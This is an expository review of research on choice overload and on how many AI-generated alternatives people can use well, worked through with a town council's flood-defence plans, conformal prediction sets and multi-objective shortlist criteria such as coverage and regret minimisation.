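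Their remedy is to compare the large menu with many smaller menus drawn from it. If only 10% of councils would keep their existing defences when offered plans B and C, no more than 10% should keep them when offered those two and four others. In their experiment, people chose among sums of numbers written out in words, with up to 12 options plus a default. On average, people took the default less often from the full menu than from the small ones, so comparing the averages would have shown no overload. But they took it more often from the full menu than from some of the small menus, so the new tests did detect overload.

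A stricter test suggested that similar effects began with only two options plus the default. Dean and colleagues deliberately chose a task likely to cause overload, so their results do not show how common overload is elsewhere.

### Larger and more recent experiments

The largest experiment was run on the Chinese company Alibaba's shopping sites. Long, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, studied 1.6 million shoppers who had asked a seller about a product but not bought it within five minutes. Each received an automatic message showing that product, either alone or followed by one, two or three similar ones. Shoppers were most likely to buy when the message showed two products. Up to 64% of the decline in buying beyond two products came from fewer people clicking on anything. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many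 for Online Shoppers* adds that the drop was larger for more expensive products and during the working week.

These people had already found something they liked and could freely ignore the message. Much of the effect came from shoppers who never opened a product page, whereas a council with a flood problem will presumably open the report. Sales also don't show whether the buyers chose well. The result might be useful to an engineer who wants any plan approved, but it is less useful to one who wants the council to find the best plan.

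The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) reports that readers shown ten related articles instead of one clicked on twice as many articles in total. The click rate per recommendation fell, which the researchers took as a possible sign of overload. But we would also expect the rate to fall if readers found the extra articles useful and did not need all ten.

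For *No Such Thing as Too Much Chocolate*, Moser, Phelan and colleagues built an online chocolate shop and randomly gave 611 people a choice of 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 bars. One in ten would receive the bar they picked. Average satisfaction was 6.13 out of 7 and showed no clear trend as the number of bars increased. In their linear model, the plausible effects of going from 12 bars to 72 ranged from a drop of about a third of a point to a very slight rise. Iyengar and Lepper had found that adding just 24 chocolates lowered satisfaction by 0.8 points.

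The shop had no menu smaller than 12, so the results could not show whether six options would have been better. Everyone also had to choose, so nobody could defer. Online shopping does not seem to prevent overload altogether. In four experiments, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021, *Consumer Vigilance and Choice Overload in Online Shopping*) found that the size of an online menu affected both how difficult people found the choice and how often they put it off.

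In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) gave 2,248 people £2.50 each to keep or donate to charity. The average donation was £1.59, and offering more charities raised it by about £0.04. People with more charities to choose from were more satisfied but also felt more regret.

Letting people divide their money among several charities had a larger effect, at £0.23. People avoided the decision more often only when they had many charities to choose from and could not divide the money. A council usually has to choose one plan, so it resembles the group that avoided the decision more often. But it may be able to combine parts of two plans, which would ease the choice.

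Yeganloo and colleagues contrast their results with a 2023 study of an Indonesian donation site, where people gave most when they saw 3 possible recipients, less with 8 and less still with 10. Each recipient on the site was a person with a photograph and a detailed story, while the British participants saw a list of charities. Ten stories take much longer to read than ten names, and flood plans are closer to the stories in how long they take to read.

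### Too few options

*Choice deprivation* means having fewer options than one wants. Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* describes a survey in which about 7,400 people in six countries estimated how many options they had when choosing soft drinks, cars, homes, doctors, jobs and education, and how many they would ideally have. They reported too few options 51% of the time, too many 14% and the ideal number 35%. Having too few usually went with a larger drop in satisfaction than having too many.

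People may not consider the effort of choosing when they name an ideal number of options. The shoppers who gathered at the display of 24 jams might have said they wanted 24. The survey also doesn't establish that having too few options caused the dissatisfaction, since someone with two doctors to choose from may live in a place where both are bad. Still, it covers jobs, homes and medical care, which are far more important choices than jam. Someone who receives three plans from a staff that considered forty could easily have too few options and may not realize it.

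### Is seven the limit?

The popular rule against offering more than about seven options is based on an old estimate of how many items fit in working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use. The number comes from a 1956 essay by the psychologist George Miller, partly about how many digits or words people can repeat after hearing them once. Later estimates of how many items people can hold without rehearsing or grouping them are nearer four.

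These are limits on memory, and a council with a table in front of it does not have to remember it. It can compare two plans, write down the better one and move on. Even if memory were the constraint, a limit of seven plans would be too high, because the six flood plans contain 24 figures and even two plans contain eight. The limit is more relevant to a spoken briefing, where a councillor may have forgotten plan A by the time the engineer reaches plan F.

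The experiments don't support seven as the best number of options either. Alibaba's shoppers bought most when they had two products to choose from, and the Indonesian donors gave most when they had three recipients. Moser and colleagues describe one study in which people were most likely to buy a pen when they had 8 to 14 to choose from, and another in which people were most satisfied with a gift box when they had 10 or 15 options. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no relationship, linear or curved, between the size of the large menu and the amount of overload.

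How much people must read about each option seems to matter more than the number of options. One set of experiments compared menus of 6 and 30 options. People were slightly more satisfied with the larger menu when each pencil was described by one attribute (an effect of −0.12), but less satisfied with it when each had six (0.81). The effect reversed in the same way for MP3 players, from −0.28 with four attributes to 0.54 with nine. It therefore makes little sense to limit the number of plans without considering the length of each one.

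### From shoppers to people approving plans

The shopping experiments are weak evidence about how many plans a council should see. Most measured purchases or satisfaction, and few could show whether anyone had chosen the best option. The products were cheap and shoppers lost nothing by walking away, whereas a town that delays its decision may flood. Many experiments also deliberately used unfamiliar products so that people could not rely on existing preferences, but a flood engineer or an experienced minister may know exactly what to look for and benefit from a longer list. A council also has several members with different priorities, and a longer list is more likely to include a plan that most of them can accept.

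In other respects, a council is more prone to overload than someone buying jam. Its plans have many attributes and, once someone has removed the dominated ones, every comparison involves a tradeoff. Its members may also be short of time. In one experiment with chocolates, the effect of a larger menu was 1.21 under time pressure and 0.08 without it, though each figure came from only 21 people. Councillors also have to explain their decision in public. Scheibehenne and colleagues found overload in a charity experiment when people knew they would have to justify their choice. Finally, a council choosing a type of defence it has never used may have no settled preferences.

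The number of options that works in a shop does not carry over to the council's decision, but the conditions that make choosing harder probably do. Experiments with AI-generated options test some of these conditions in settings closer to the council's. The model gives the town reason to care at least as much about how well it judges plans as about how many it sees. If the correlation between ratings and true value is 0.5, going from three plans to six adds about 0.21 standard deviations, or £1.7m, before costs. Staying with three plans and raising the correlation to 0.75 adds the same amount.

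## How many AI-generated alternatives people can use

An AI system can write a fortieth flood plan almost as easily as a fourth, so the number of plans worth presenting depends on the people reading them and why they want alternatives. The council might want a better plan than the one it has. It might also want to know what assumptions a plan rests on, or how uncertain the system's answer is. Few experiments have varied the number of AI-generated options, and most of those bear on only one of these purposes.

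### Picking the best of several designs

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 29 drone hobbyists and 127 engineering students to pick the best drone for a job from sets of 2, 8 and 16 AI-generated designs. Each participant saw every set as 3D pictures, as performance figures, and as both together. The researchers calculated which design was best from how close each came to an imaginary drone with the best figure on every measure and how far it was from one with the worst. The table shows how often people picked that design.

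| Designs shown | Random guess | Figures only | Pictures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 97% | 11% | 64% |
| 8 | 13% | 48% | 1% | 30% |
| 16 | 6% | 41% | 1% | 24% |

Accuracy falls as the number of designs grows, but each number of designs came with a different design problem, so the fall may have little to do with how many designs people saw. In the two-design problem, the best drone beat the other on everything the researchers scored. It hovered twice as long, lifted nearly twice as much and cost less. The problems with more designs involved real tradeoffs. In the 16-design problem, the best drone hovered longest and lifted most but cost $1,584, while the second most popular choice among people who saw only figures cost $646. Someone who chose the cheaper drone because they cared more about cost than the researchers did would have been counted as wrong.

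The results for the two larger menus are easier to compare with each other. When given only figures, people achieved 40% of the possible improvement over guessing with 8 designs and 37% with 16. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the results, because half of the students saw 16 designs before 8 and did about as well as the rest. Xu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of designs on screen, but acknowledge that they did not set out to test menu size.

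The comparison of pictures with figures is more reliable, because people judged the same designs each time. With pictures alone, they did far worse than chance because they preferred symmetrical drones with all the propellers level with the body, and the best designs did not look like that. Adding pictures to the figures also lowered accuracy. In the two-design problem, 55 of the 155 people who had picked the better drone from its figures switched to the more conventional one after seeing the pictures as well.

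This may not have been a mistake, since the instructions warned that the designs might not work in real life and asked people to use their engineering judgement. A simulator can also miss problems that an engineer would spot in a picture. But a council that sees an artist's impression of each flood plan could easily reject a good one because it looks odd. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the figures first and adding the pictures later.

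### Short lists that nearly always contain the answer

In another line of research, a system narrows the options and a person chooses from those left. The options are usually labels, such as the possible names for an object in a photograph, so researchers can check whether people chose correctly.

*Conformal prediction* is a common way to decide which labels go on the list. It needs a classifier, which is a program that gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1, and some calibration examples whose correct labels are already known. The procedure is:

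1. For each calibration example, subtract the correct label's score from 1. A high result means that the classifier gave the right answer a low score.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, α.
3. Sort the n results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold. With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, it is the 90th result.
4. For each new case, list every label for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the threshold.

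If the threshold is 0.8, every label that scores at least 0.2 goes on the list. A photograph with scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a list of one label, and a photograph with scores of 0.40, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.05 gets a list of three. The list will contain the right label at least 90% of the time on average if new cases resemble the calibration examples. This guarantee may fail for some groups of cases, such as those with long lists.

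A lower α makes the list longer, so the list omits the right answer less often but is harder to choose from. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary expert, who always recognises the right label if it is on the list, and an imaginary guesser, who picks from the list at random. Suppose lists of two labels contain the answer 90% of the time and lists of five contain it 98% of the time. The expert scores 90% with the short lists and 98% with the long ones, but the guesser's score drops from 45% to about 20%. Real people fall between the two, so the best length depends on how good they are at the task.

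In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) developed a way to find the best α from people's answers. They assume that anyone who finds the right label in a long list would also have found it in a shorter list that contained it. One answer therefore provides evidence about many values of α, so the system needs far fewer trials than if it tested each value separately.

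A study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted photographs into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the AI classifier was right 85% of the time. When people were given a list of labels from the classifier, they did better if they had to choose from the list than if they could also choose another label. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who could choose an unlisted label got some cases right when the correct label was missing from the list, but made more mistakes when it was there.

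That is a poor argument for making a council choose from the plans it receives. Conformal prediction needs past cases with known right answers, and a town has no collection of past flood problems for which the best plan is known, so nobody could say how often the list would leave out the best plan. The council can also reasonably reject every plan and ask for more, which is never an option on a list of photograph labels.

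### Removing the weaker moves

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from labels to actions. Its 1,600 participants played a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. An AI system scored every burning tile, and players could choose only from those with scores close to the best.

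The system first rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then offers every tile that satisfies

score + small random boost ≥ 1 − ε

where ε (epsilon) sets how much freedom the player has. At 1 the player can choose any burning tile, and at 0 almost always only the system's favourite. The random boost makes the results change smoothly with ε, which helps the researchers search for the best value. The number of tiles on offer varies from turn to turn, depending on how many are nearly as good as the best.

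Players did best when ε was around 0.1. They did about 30% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI system playing alone, measured by how many tiles caught fire. Most of the improvement therefore came from the system, which was already much better than people at the game. The researchers found the best value of ε from the same games they used to measure its benefit, so the 2.3% may be a little too high.

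The same rule could shorten the flood menu. For the council that cares most about homes, the weighted totals can be rescaled so that its best plan, C, scores 1 and its worst, A, scores 0. D then scores 0.96, B scores 0.71 and F scores about 0.01. Without the random boost, the council would see C and D if ε were 0.1, and B as well if ε were 0.3. But if the system gave all four objectives equal weight, an ε of 0.1 would leave only plan A, this council's least favorite. In the game, the player and the system had the same goal, saving trees. A system that shortens a council's menu needs to use the council's priorities, or else a larger ε.

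These experiments support removing clearly worse options when the system's scores are reliable and reflect the person's goal, but they do not support any fixed number of options for someone looking for the best one. The evidence for removing options is fairly strong for sorting photographs, but for choosing actions it comes from a single game. None of it comes from choosing between long written plans.

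### Seeing what an AI system assumed

People often leave out details when they give an AI system a task, so the system has to fill them in. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The system assumes that all the children are state residents, who get cheaper tickets, and the teacher discovers the surcharge at the door. The price was correct for the request as written, and checking the website would not have revealed the problem. Also showing the non-resident price might have revealed it.

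Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 48 people with some statistical training two questions about data, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For each question, the researchers used nine defensible, expert-designed analyses, whose results ranged from a negative effect to a positive one. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing results that the researchers described as AI-generated. For one question, they saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw either three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest) or all nine.

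The table shows the estimated differences, with the range of plausible values in brackets. The last three rows use scales from 1 to 9.

| Measure | Several instead of one | Nine instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Distance from the median result (standardised) | −0.95 (−1.78 to −0.10) | −0.45 (−1.66 to 0.77) |
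| Time spent (seconds) | +138 (103 to 173) | +26 (−64 to 115) |
| Mental load from the task itself | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Mental load from the display | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
| Useful mental effort | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |

People who saw several analyses gave less weight to extreme results and ended up closer to the median than people who saw only one, but they spent over two minutes longer and found the task harder. The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance, though they departed from their plan by removing some extreme weights of advice, which measure how far people moved toward the results they saw. The single analysis was deliberately misleading, and someone who sees only the median result has much less to gain from seeing others.

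The comparison of three analyses with nine was not preregistered, and only 24 people saw each number of analyses. Every range in the last column includes zero, so nine analyses might be somewhat better than three or no better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a sample of three as a promising middle ground, which is a reasonable suggestion, but the experiment can't establish that three is enough. The three were also chosen to cover the full range of results, and three similar analyses would presumably have helped much less.

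Participants seldom came up with alternatives themselves. When researchers asked them what they would try next, only six named a specific variable to add or a different statistical model. This is a good reason for the system to supply the alternatives. But some people who saw several analyses looked for the single correct one, and one person chose the one that best matched their beliefs.

Alternatives are less useful if people can't understand them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in AI-written analyses of sales data. They warned everyone that the AI system often made mistakes and offered bonuses to the best performers. Ten people read ordinary explanations, and another 18 read explanations divided into clear steps. For half of the second group's eight tasks, each step also came with two alternatives.

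People who saw alternatives along with clear steps found more flaws in four tasks, and fewer in three, than people who saw only clear steps. In one of those three, the AI system had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw only clear steps noticed, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. The alternatives in such tasks were technical and may have distracted people from a simple mistake. Where alternatives helped, most of the flaws people found were unrelated to the alternatives, so the extra text may just have made people think harder. Each group had only nine people, so either pattern could be partly due to chance.

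One likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that the statistical analyses came with results. Participants could see that another method reversed the answer even if they knew little about the method. The marketing professionals read that a different technique might be "more robust to outliers", but not how it would have changed the sales forecast. Reading that plan B protects 600 homes under one rainfall forecast and 350 under another would probably help the council more than reading a description of the two forecasting methods.

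Moderately strong evidence supports showing people more than one result when the goal is to reveal assumptions. Two or three well-chosen results are a sensible starting point, though the evidence for any particular number is weak.

### Showing how sure the system is

With conformal prediction, a classifier lists one label when it is fairly confident and more, such as five, when it is not, so the length of the list can itself be informative. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit from this. Its 450 participants named objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the classifier's top three labels, and others saw conformal lists of varying length. The researchers matched the two kinds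 of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

The varying lists averaged 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 labels in the three tasks. In every task, people who saw them were more accurate than people who always saw three labels, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers had preregistered this comparison. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with varying lists and 55.4% with three labels. The varying lists did not consistently save time.

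Varying lists were both shorter and more informative, so the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered. Their advantage was greatest when the list contained only one label. In a follow-up on the emotion task, the researchers used slightly longer lists, averaging 2.8 labels. Accuracy was 56.9%, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

In the emotion task, the classifier's top answer alone was right 67.2% of the time, more often than people with either kind of list. It was also more accurate than they were at classifying names. The lists did not show which label the classifier ranked first, so people could not just adopt its top answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related criticism that there is no clear best way for a person to use such a list. A list of three labels could mean that all three are about equally likely or that one is far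 ahead, and those situations call for different decisions. Accurate probabilities for each option would distinguish them.

Contradictory answers can also make people more cautious. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants' answers matched a language model's about 62% of the time when its responses were inconsistent, and more often when they were consistent. People who first watched a video presenting language models as machines were especially wary of the inconsistent responses.

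In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates with advice from one, three or five AI systems, each of which was right 70% of the time. People predicted more accurately with three systems than with one for income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not clearly so for reoffending. Five systems were not significantly better than one in any task.

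With three advisers, people's answers depended heavily on whether the advisers agreed. In the income task, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when one of the three dissented. But people who had started with the wrong answer also switched to the right one less often when the advisers were split (46% of the time) than when they were unanimous (90%). With five advisers, accuracy improved after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split. The researchers attribute this to confusion, though people may also gain less from a narrow majority because it is right less often.

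If the advisers had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But they had all learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably shared many of their errors. Five flood plans from one AI system would probably share many errors too. If all five include a sea wall, the council has learned much more about how that system designs flood defences than about whether the town needs a wall.

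The best-supported way to show uncertainty is to vary the number of options, giving one when the system is confident and a few when it is not. The preregistered experiment provides fairly strong evidence for this on short questions with known answers. Results from two of three tasks give some support for using three advisers on a panel. Neither finding establishes how many flood plans a council should request, because a long list may mean only that the system can generate many designs for a wall.

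## Choosing a few plans to represent many

Removing dominated plans is the natural first step in shortening a list, but it helps less as the number of objectives grows. Suppose 1,000 plans have random scores, and each plan's score on one objective is independent of its scores on the others. The table shows how many plans we should expect to be undominated.

| Objectives | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
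|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undominated plans | 7.5 | 29 | 76 | 157 | 401 | 765 |

The figures come from a recurrence. If M(N, m) is the expected number of undominated plans among N plans with m objectives, then

M(N, m) = sum over k from 1 to N of M(k, m − 1) / k, with M(N, 1) = 1

We can see why by ranking the plans from best to worst on the last objective. The plans that dominate the kth plan are those that rank above it and also beat it on all the other objectives. Of the first k plans, an average of M(k, m − 1) are undominated on those other objectives, and the kth is as likely as any to be one of them, so its chance of being undominated is M(k, m − 1) / k. With two objectives the chance is 1/k, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000 is about 7.5. For six plans and four objectives the formula gives 4.7, so the town's five undominated plans out of six are about what we should expect.

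*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) shows that as the list of plans grows, nearly every plan is undominated if the number of objectives stays clearly above the natural logarithm of the number of plans. For 1,000 plans, that logarithm is about 7.

Real scores are seldom independent. Plans that protect more homes usually cost more, and this conflict leaves more plans undominated. With two independent objectives, the number of undominated plans grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018) shows that it grows with the square root if the scores are spread evenly over a disc, so four times as many plans would leave about twice as many undominated. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, put the usual number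 for a problem with five objectives in the hundreds, so someone still has to choose a few to show the council.

### What makes a good shortlist

Weuste and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones*, give three aims, which they trace to Sayın and to Faulkenberg and Wiecek. Writing S for the shortlist and d for the distance between two plans' scores, the aims are:

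- *Cardinality*, the number of plans in S, should be small.
- *Coverage*, the largest value over all plans a of (the smallest d(a, s) over plans s in S), should be low, so that no omitted plan is far from a chosen one.
- *Uniformity* or spacing, the smallest d(s, t) over pairs of plans in S, should be high, so that no two chosen plans are nearly the same.

The aims conflict because adding a plan can improve coverage but also lengthens the list and may crowd it. The experiments on menu size showed that the right length depends on the reader and the plans, so this section simply assumes a list of three plans.

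We can choose three of the five undominated flood plans by measuring the distance between two plans as their largest difference on any objective, using the earlier scores from 0 to 1. Plans A and B differ most on the homes objective, by 0.46, and so do C and F. Every other pair is at least 0.5 apart, and D is at least 0.73 from every other plan. The best shortlists therefore contain D, either A or B, and either C or F. These four shortlists, ACD, ADF, BCD and BDF, tie with a coverage of 0.46.

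The tied shortlists differ in ways that matter a great deal to some councils. A council with only £30m can afford nothing in BCD or BDF. A council that puts all its weight on wetland would choose F, which scores 1, but the best plan for it in ACD is A, which scores 0.83. That is 0.17 less, or five hectares. If this council refuses to lose any wetland, it cannot accept any plan in ACD.

Other criteria measure something different:

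- *Directed coverage* replaces distance with shortfall, the total amount by which an omitted plan beats a chosen one. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, introduced it because ordinary distance ignores which of two plans is better.
- *Hypervolume* is the volume of all score combinations that beat a fixed reference point and that some plan on the shortlist matches or beats. A larger volume is better.
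- *Clustering* sorts plans into groups with similar scores and takes one from each group.
- *Knee points* are plans beyond which a further gain on one objective suddenly costs much more on another. Going from A to B costs £50,000 for each extra home, but going from B to C costs £75,000, so B is a mild knee.
- A *regret-minimising set* limits what anyone can lose by seeing only the shortlist.

For a given set of weights, the regret ratio in *Computing optimal k-regret minimizing sets with top-k depth contours* (2012) is

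(best score among all plans − best score on the shortlist) / best score among all plans

The usual aim is to choose the plans that minimize the largest value of this ratio across all possible weights. For ACD, the worst case is a council that puts about 12% of its weight on homes and the rest on wetland. That council loses 20%, and no other set of three plans has a smaller worst-case loss.

| Criterion | Plans it picks | What it protects | What it can drop |
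|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | ACD, ADF, BCD or BDF | Plans unlike the rest | The only plan within someone's fixed limit |
| Uniformity | ADF | Variety | Compromises such as B and C |
| Directed coverage | ABC | Plans with large advantages | Plans with only a small advantage over a chosen one |
| Hypervolume | BCF or ABC | Plans that do fairly well on everything | Extreme plans |
| Clustering | D, one of A and B, one of C and F | One plan of each type | Unusual plans inside a large group |
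| Knee points | B (on cost and homes) | Good value at the margin | Plans for people with one strong priority |
| Maximum regret | ACD | Every possible weighting | Plans that are never far ahead, or that a fixed limit requires |

Directed coverage drops D because D's only advantage over C is 150 more homes. Ordinary coverage always keeps D because D is much worse than the others on wetland, which is a poor reason to show a plan to a council.

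Hypervolume depends on the reference point. If the reference point is the worst score on every objective, A and D add no volume because each scores zero on at least one objective, and the best three plans are B, C and F. Moving the reference point down by 0.1 on each objective brings A back in place of F.

Boehmer and Wittmann also checked whether improving a chosen plan could cause a criterion to drop it. Uniformity and ordinary coverage have this flaw, but directed coverage doesn't. For example, if the builders found a way to finish F in three years instead of five, F would be closer to A, and uniformity would replace F with C. However, uniformity is the only one of the three criteria that never picks two almost identical plans.

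On 19 benchmark problems, shortlists chosen for uniformity or coverage were typically more than 50% worse on directed coverage than the best available shortlist. The choice of criterion therefore changes the shortlist substantially, but the experiment scored shortlists by formula and did not test whether they help people choose better.

*Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) points out another weakness of maximum regret. It treats every set of weights as equally important, however few people hold it. Very few councils, for example, would put 88% of their weight on wetland. The paper instead minimises average regret, which gives common preferences more influence. This requires an estimate of how common each preference is, and it can leave a minority with a poor choice.

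### Finding the shortlist

There are about 18 million ways to choose 5 plans from 76, and the number rises quickly with longer lists. Boehmer and Wittmann show that finding the best shortlist for coverage, directed coverage or uniformity is easy with two objectives but NP-hard with three, so no known method stays fast for every large problem. Minimising regret is similarly hard with three or more objectives. *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a version that compares the shortlist with the kth-best plan.

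Programs therefore often use greedy algorithms, which add whichever plan helps most at each step and never remove any. The list's hypervolume is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible, a guarantee that *Top-k Pareto Bandits* (2026) takes from a 1978 theorem. It holds because a plan adds less volume the more plans are already on the list. The same property lets a program skip most of the calculations, which is how Chen, Ishibuchi and Shang made the original greedy method hundreds of times faster on many test problems in *Lazy Greedy Hypervolume Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (2020).

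A simple method for coverage is to start with any plan and repeatedly add the one farthest from those already chosen. The resulting coverage value is at most twice the best possible. In the flood example, this method finds one of the four best shortlists whichever plan it starts from.

### Plans that differ in kind

All of these criteria compare scores, but plans with similar scores can have very different designs. A flood wall and a scheme to restore the upstream floodplain might both cost £35m and protect 600 homes. A program that compares only scores would treat one as a duplicate, although residents might feel strongly about which they get. Conversely, three plans with widely spaced scores could all be walls of different heights. Osika and colleagues note that grouping plans well by score may not group them well by design, and describe a method that searches for groups that are distinct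 in both.

*Modelling to generate alternatives* (MGA) deliberately looks for plans that differ in design, because many plans are almost as good as the best one and the gap may be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) adds that people may prefer one of these plans for reasons that are hard to express mathematically, such as political support.

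*ORACLE* (2025) gives the general form for energy systems. At each step, the program minimises w · z, where z lists the amounts of various design features and w gives each feature a weight. The design must meet all the technical requirements and satisfy

cost ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest possible cost

where ε is the extra cost people are willing to consider. Most MGA methods differ only in how they choose w. In the classic "hop-skip-jump" version, which *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) sets out, the program finds the cheapest design, then looks for one within the cost limit that uses as little as possible of whatever earlier designs used. It repeats this until the designs stop changing much.

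Suppose the town needs to protect at least 550 homes, and the cheapest way to do so is plan B, which is mainly a wall. With an ε of 0.15, the program can consider plans costing up to about £40m. If plan E relies on upstream reservoirs, the program might find it when searching for a design with less wall. B dominates E, so the usual first step would have removed E, but MGA exists because tables often leave out things that people care about.

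No program can generate every feasible design, so modellers using MGA decide which features to vary, without knowing which tradeoffs matter to the people affected. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2025) proposes bringing those people into the process. MGA also tends to produce far too many plans for anyone to read, and participants in one earlier energy project found the large set hard to interpret.

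Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, tried to solve both problems while planning a carbon-free energy supply for Ruhr University Bochum, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 German households. They interviewed 11 stakeholders about their objectives and used these to guide the search, which produced 691 plans. They then ranked the plans by each stakeholder's preferences to show where people agreed and which ranges of each technology they might accept. Asking about objectives before generating plans makes the modellers' own interests less likely to determine how the plans vary. But a decision-maker can use 691 plans only because they are ranked, and the ranking depends on the preferences people gave in their interviews.

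### Small portfolios for many preferences

Researchers in machine learning have recently applied the idea behind regret-minimising sets to *policies*, which are rules for what to do in each situation. A *portfolio* is a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every preference in some range.

A portfolio of two flood plans can guarantee much more than a single plan. On the earlier scores, showing B alone guarantees any council a plan with at least 46% of the best score available under its own weights. Showing A and C guarantees 77%, and adding D raises that to 80%.

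Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, built portfolios for people who disagree about fairness. Their measure of a policy's value is the generalised mean of what N groups receive:

(average of xᵢᵖ over the N groups)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the worst-off groups count for more, until at minus infinity only the worst-off group counts. One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages to mothers and has health workers phone a limited number of them each week. A single well-chosen policy for deciding whom to phone achieved at least 92.4% of the best value for every p tested, and two policies achieved 98.2%. Two policies picked at random achieved 54.5%. "Best" here means the best of a fixed collection of trained policies, so a better policy outside the collection would lower these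 figures. None of the portfolios in the three test problems needed more than ten policies.

In *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), Kim, Moondra and colleagues did the same for language models that balance objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For every set of weights, some model in the portfolio must score at least

(1 − ε) × best possible score − δ

where ε and δ are the losses the developer will tolerate. The largest portfolios they report for their four tasks had three to six models. For one task, their method considered a grid of 14,911 sets of weights but trained only 11 or 12 models, and kept 5.

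Spacing the weights evenly did not work as well. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on two objectives gave almost the same answer as a model with all its weight on one of them. The new method chose weights of 70% and 30%, which produced a different answer from either extreme. Choosing the final models by clustering also generally gave worse results than checking directly which models were still needed. An engineer who asks an AI system for "a balanced plan" and "a plan that puts homes first" could likewise receive two nearly identical plans, so the engineer should compare the plans themselves before counting them as two options.

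### Who draws up the shortlist

Whoever chooses the objectives, the scale and the criterion can change the shortlist without changing any plan. If an engineer left the wetland column out of the flood table, B would dominate F, because B is cheaper, quicker and protects more homes, and F would be dropped before anyone applied a criterion. The choice of scale can also change the shortlist. If someone added a £200m plan that protected all 1,000 homes, the existing cost differences would shrink to less than a quarter of their current size on the scale, and two plans £15m apart would look much more alike.

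The council can reduce this influence by agreeing on the objectives and any fixed limits before anyone makes the shortlist. It should also be able to see why each plan was left out and look at the full set, perhaps in one of the plots a later section describes.

If a language model does the shortlisting, its errors may also depend on the length of the list. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (September 2026), Lin, Seth and colleagues gave models questions with one correct answer and increased the number of options. On a medical diagnosis task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. Three smaller open models fell to 9% or less with 640.

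To test the effect of text length alone, Lin and colleagues added irrelevant text without adding options. Accuracy on the diagnosis task fell by only a few percentage points on average. The order of the options also mattered. With 160 options, the three open models made between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. A shortlist could therefore favour the flood plans that the generating system wrote first.

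Two remedies each raised a small model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options. One splits the options into small groups, picks a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners. The other shuffles the options several times and combines the answers. Newer models may handle long lists better, but any model is easy to test by shuffling the plans and checking whether its shortlist changes.

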